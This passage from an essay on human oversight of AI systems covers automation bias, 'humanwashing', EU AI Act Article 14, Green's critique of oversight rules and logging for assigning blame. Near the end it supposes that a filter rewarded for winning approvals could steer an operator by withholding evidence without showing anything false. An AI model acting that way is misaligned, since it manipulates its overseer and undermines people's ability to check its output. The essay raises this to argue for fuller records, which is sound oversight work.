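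Adding a supervisor can also shift responsibility between people. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They held everyone else connected with the machine less responsible when it had a supervisor. This resembles what Elish describes, although these were judgments of short stories, not court decisions.

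Other findings conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly. It also describes an experiment about a drone strike that might prevent a terrorist attack but kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If real operators expect to be judged like that pilot, they have a reason to approve any strike the machine proposes.

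Operators may feel less responsible than the public thinks they are. *Check the box!*, a study of software that helps select job applicants, describes how people can unconsciously pass responsibility to a machine that shares their task, much as they do with colleagues. This may be one cause of automation bias. Telling operators that they are accountable could make some of them check more carefully, but they still cannot check information they never receive.

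### When a human in the loop is only a label

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without describing what the human does. They compare this with greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are. They test the phrase by asking what effect the person has on the system's decisions and what evidence there is for it. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing.

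They also object to the word "loop". In early work on remote control, it meant a real circuit, in which information travelled from sensors to a controller and commands travelled back. Software that recommends whether to grant a loan has no such circuit. This objection does not apply to the robots in this field, because an operator's answer changes where the robot goes and therefore what its sensors record next. However, an operator can be part of a real circuit and still have nothing useful to add.

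Wilson and colleagues rely partly on a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better together on tasks such as creating content, but worse on decisions. They also did worse together when the AI alone was better than the people, so Wilson and colleagues suggest that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

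That conclusion does not follow from the comparison. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, an old program 65%, and the two together 74%. A new program is right 90% of the time alone and 85% with people. The new combination is less accurate than the new program alone, but much more accurate than the old combination. The survey does support the narrower point that adding a person can make a good program's decisions worse, as in the experiment with weaker students.

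Wilson and colleagues argue that the EU's proposed liability rules for AI, since withdrawn, would have given companies a reason to add a person in name only, because the rules excluded systems in which a human played a role. They see a similar weakness in EU data protection law, where some rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

They overstate this second problem. People can request their personal data no matter how an organisation makes its decisions, although their right to learn about the logic involved is narrower. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A decision can therefore fall under the rules on automated decisions even if a person signs it at the end.

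Whether the operator affects the outcome is a good test for robots, as long as missing evidence does not count as proof of no effect. Waymo does not publish how often its remote staff's answers change what a car does, and armed forces keep similar figures secret, so the public cannot tell whether these operators make a difference. Outsiders can reasonably refuse to accept the phrase "human in the loop" as evidence of safety until they see the figures.

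### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its output, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and remain alert to automation bias. Article 14 names this bias explicitly, particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. A robot that filters information for an operator fits that description very well.

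The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The listed uses include emergency triage and decisions about where to send rescuers first, so software that ranks casualties for medics would probably have to comply from December 2027. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

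Article 14 has two weaknesses when applied to a filter. First, knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions did. Second, a person can override an output only if they have some reason to doubt it. The basement operator could have been trained, alert and free to overrule the robot, and would still have marked the room clear.

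The article also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. Regulators could read this as a duty to explain what a filter leaves out and how often it omits something important. A warning such as "this robot misses about one in five faint knocks" would give the operator a reason to ask for the audio before marking a room clear. If regulators don't read the requirement this way, a company might meet it with a general warning that the system can make mistakes.

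### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they usually cannot. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm.

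Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use the algorithm. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. If its safety case relied on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can provide that oversight. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the system. In an exercise, a rescue service could produce such evidence by hiding known victims from a filter and counting how many the operators still found.

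*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of researchers from several fields, describes human oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management, because it cannot address all risks. The paper defines effective oversight as a deliberate arrangement that makes harm less frequent and less severe, including any harm that the human's own interventions cause. By this definition, a person who is present but does not reduce harm is not an effective overseer.

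Another reply is that organisations can design the overseer's job better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends attention to the user interface, the organisation of the work and how well people understand the AI. It notes that overseers are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. Some laboratory results support this approach. For example, pilots had fewer stalls when a display showed the aid's changing confidence.

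These replies show that human oversight can work under some conditions, which Green's proposal allows for. But they do not address his complaint that many rules require oversight without requiring evidence that it works. For a robot that filters information, that evidence would have to include cases where the important fact was missing from the operator's screen.

### Records that could assign responsibility

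Investigators cannot assign responsibility fairly without knowing where the missing fact was lost, because different people could be responsible at each stage. The search service would have to keep the original sensor data, an exact copy of what the operator saw and heard, and a list of what the filter discarded, with each item's score and the rule that removed it. It would also need to record which other views and answers were available, how long the operator had to respond, and how many other requests were waiting.

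| Where the fact was lost | Whose decisions to examine first |
|---|---|
| The sensors never recorded it | Whoever chose the sensors and the search route |
| A fixed rule discarded it | Whoever set, tested and approved the rule |
| A rule that the filter learned in use discarded it | The firm or service that allowed learning without further tests |
| The operator's standing instruction hid it | The operator, if they knew what the instruction would hide |
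| It was available, but there was no time to open it | Whoever set the staffing and the pace of work |
| It was on the screen and the operator missed it | The operator and the interface designers |

The row about standing instructions requires the service to have a record of who changed each threshold, when, and what tests they had seen. Without this record, the service cannot tell whether anyone understood both the rule and its likely effect, so it cannot apply the tracing condition.

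An inquiry could then replay the search. Suppose 20 operators who do not know what happened see the original display, and 18 of them mark the room clear. Another 20 see the same display but also hear the knocking, and 17 of them ask for a second look. That would be strong evidence that the filter changed the decision and that most operators would have answered as the original operator did. If most of the first group had asked for a second look, the inquiry would have more reason to examine the original operator's judgment. This test avoids the main defect of the entropy score, because random disagreement would not produce a clear difference between the groups.

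One robot can store its video without much difficulty. Ten hours at four megabits a second take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a small memory card even if the radio link could not have transmitted it. But the robot may not survive the search, so it should also send the short list of discarded items whenever it has a connection. Services would also need privacy rules, because the recordings may show injured people and could let managers watch everything an operator does.

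The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. It does not specifically require a record of everything a filter withheld. In the Austin school bus case, federal investigators published the question and the agent's wrong answer, but not what the agent had seen.

A partial log can make unfair blame more likely. If a company records every click an operator makes but not what its filter discards, the log will show only the operator's mistakes. A filter rewarded for winning approvals could also steer an operator without showing anything false, and only a record of the evidence it withheld would reveal this. The company that designs the filter usually decides what the log contains, so an outside body should set minimum logging requirements before an accident gives anyone a reason to want less recorded.
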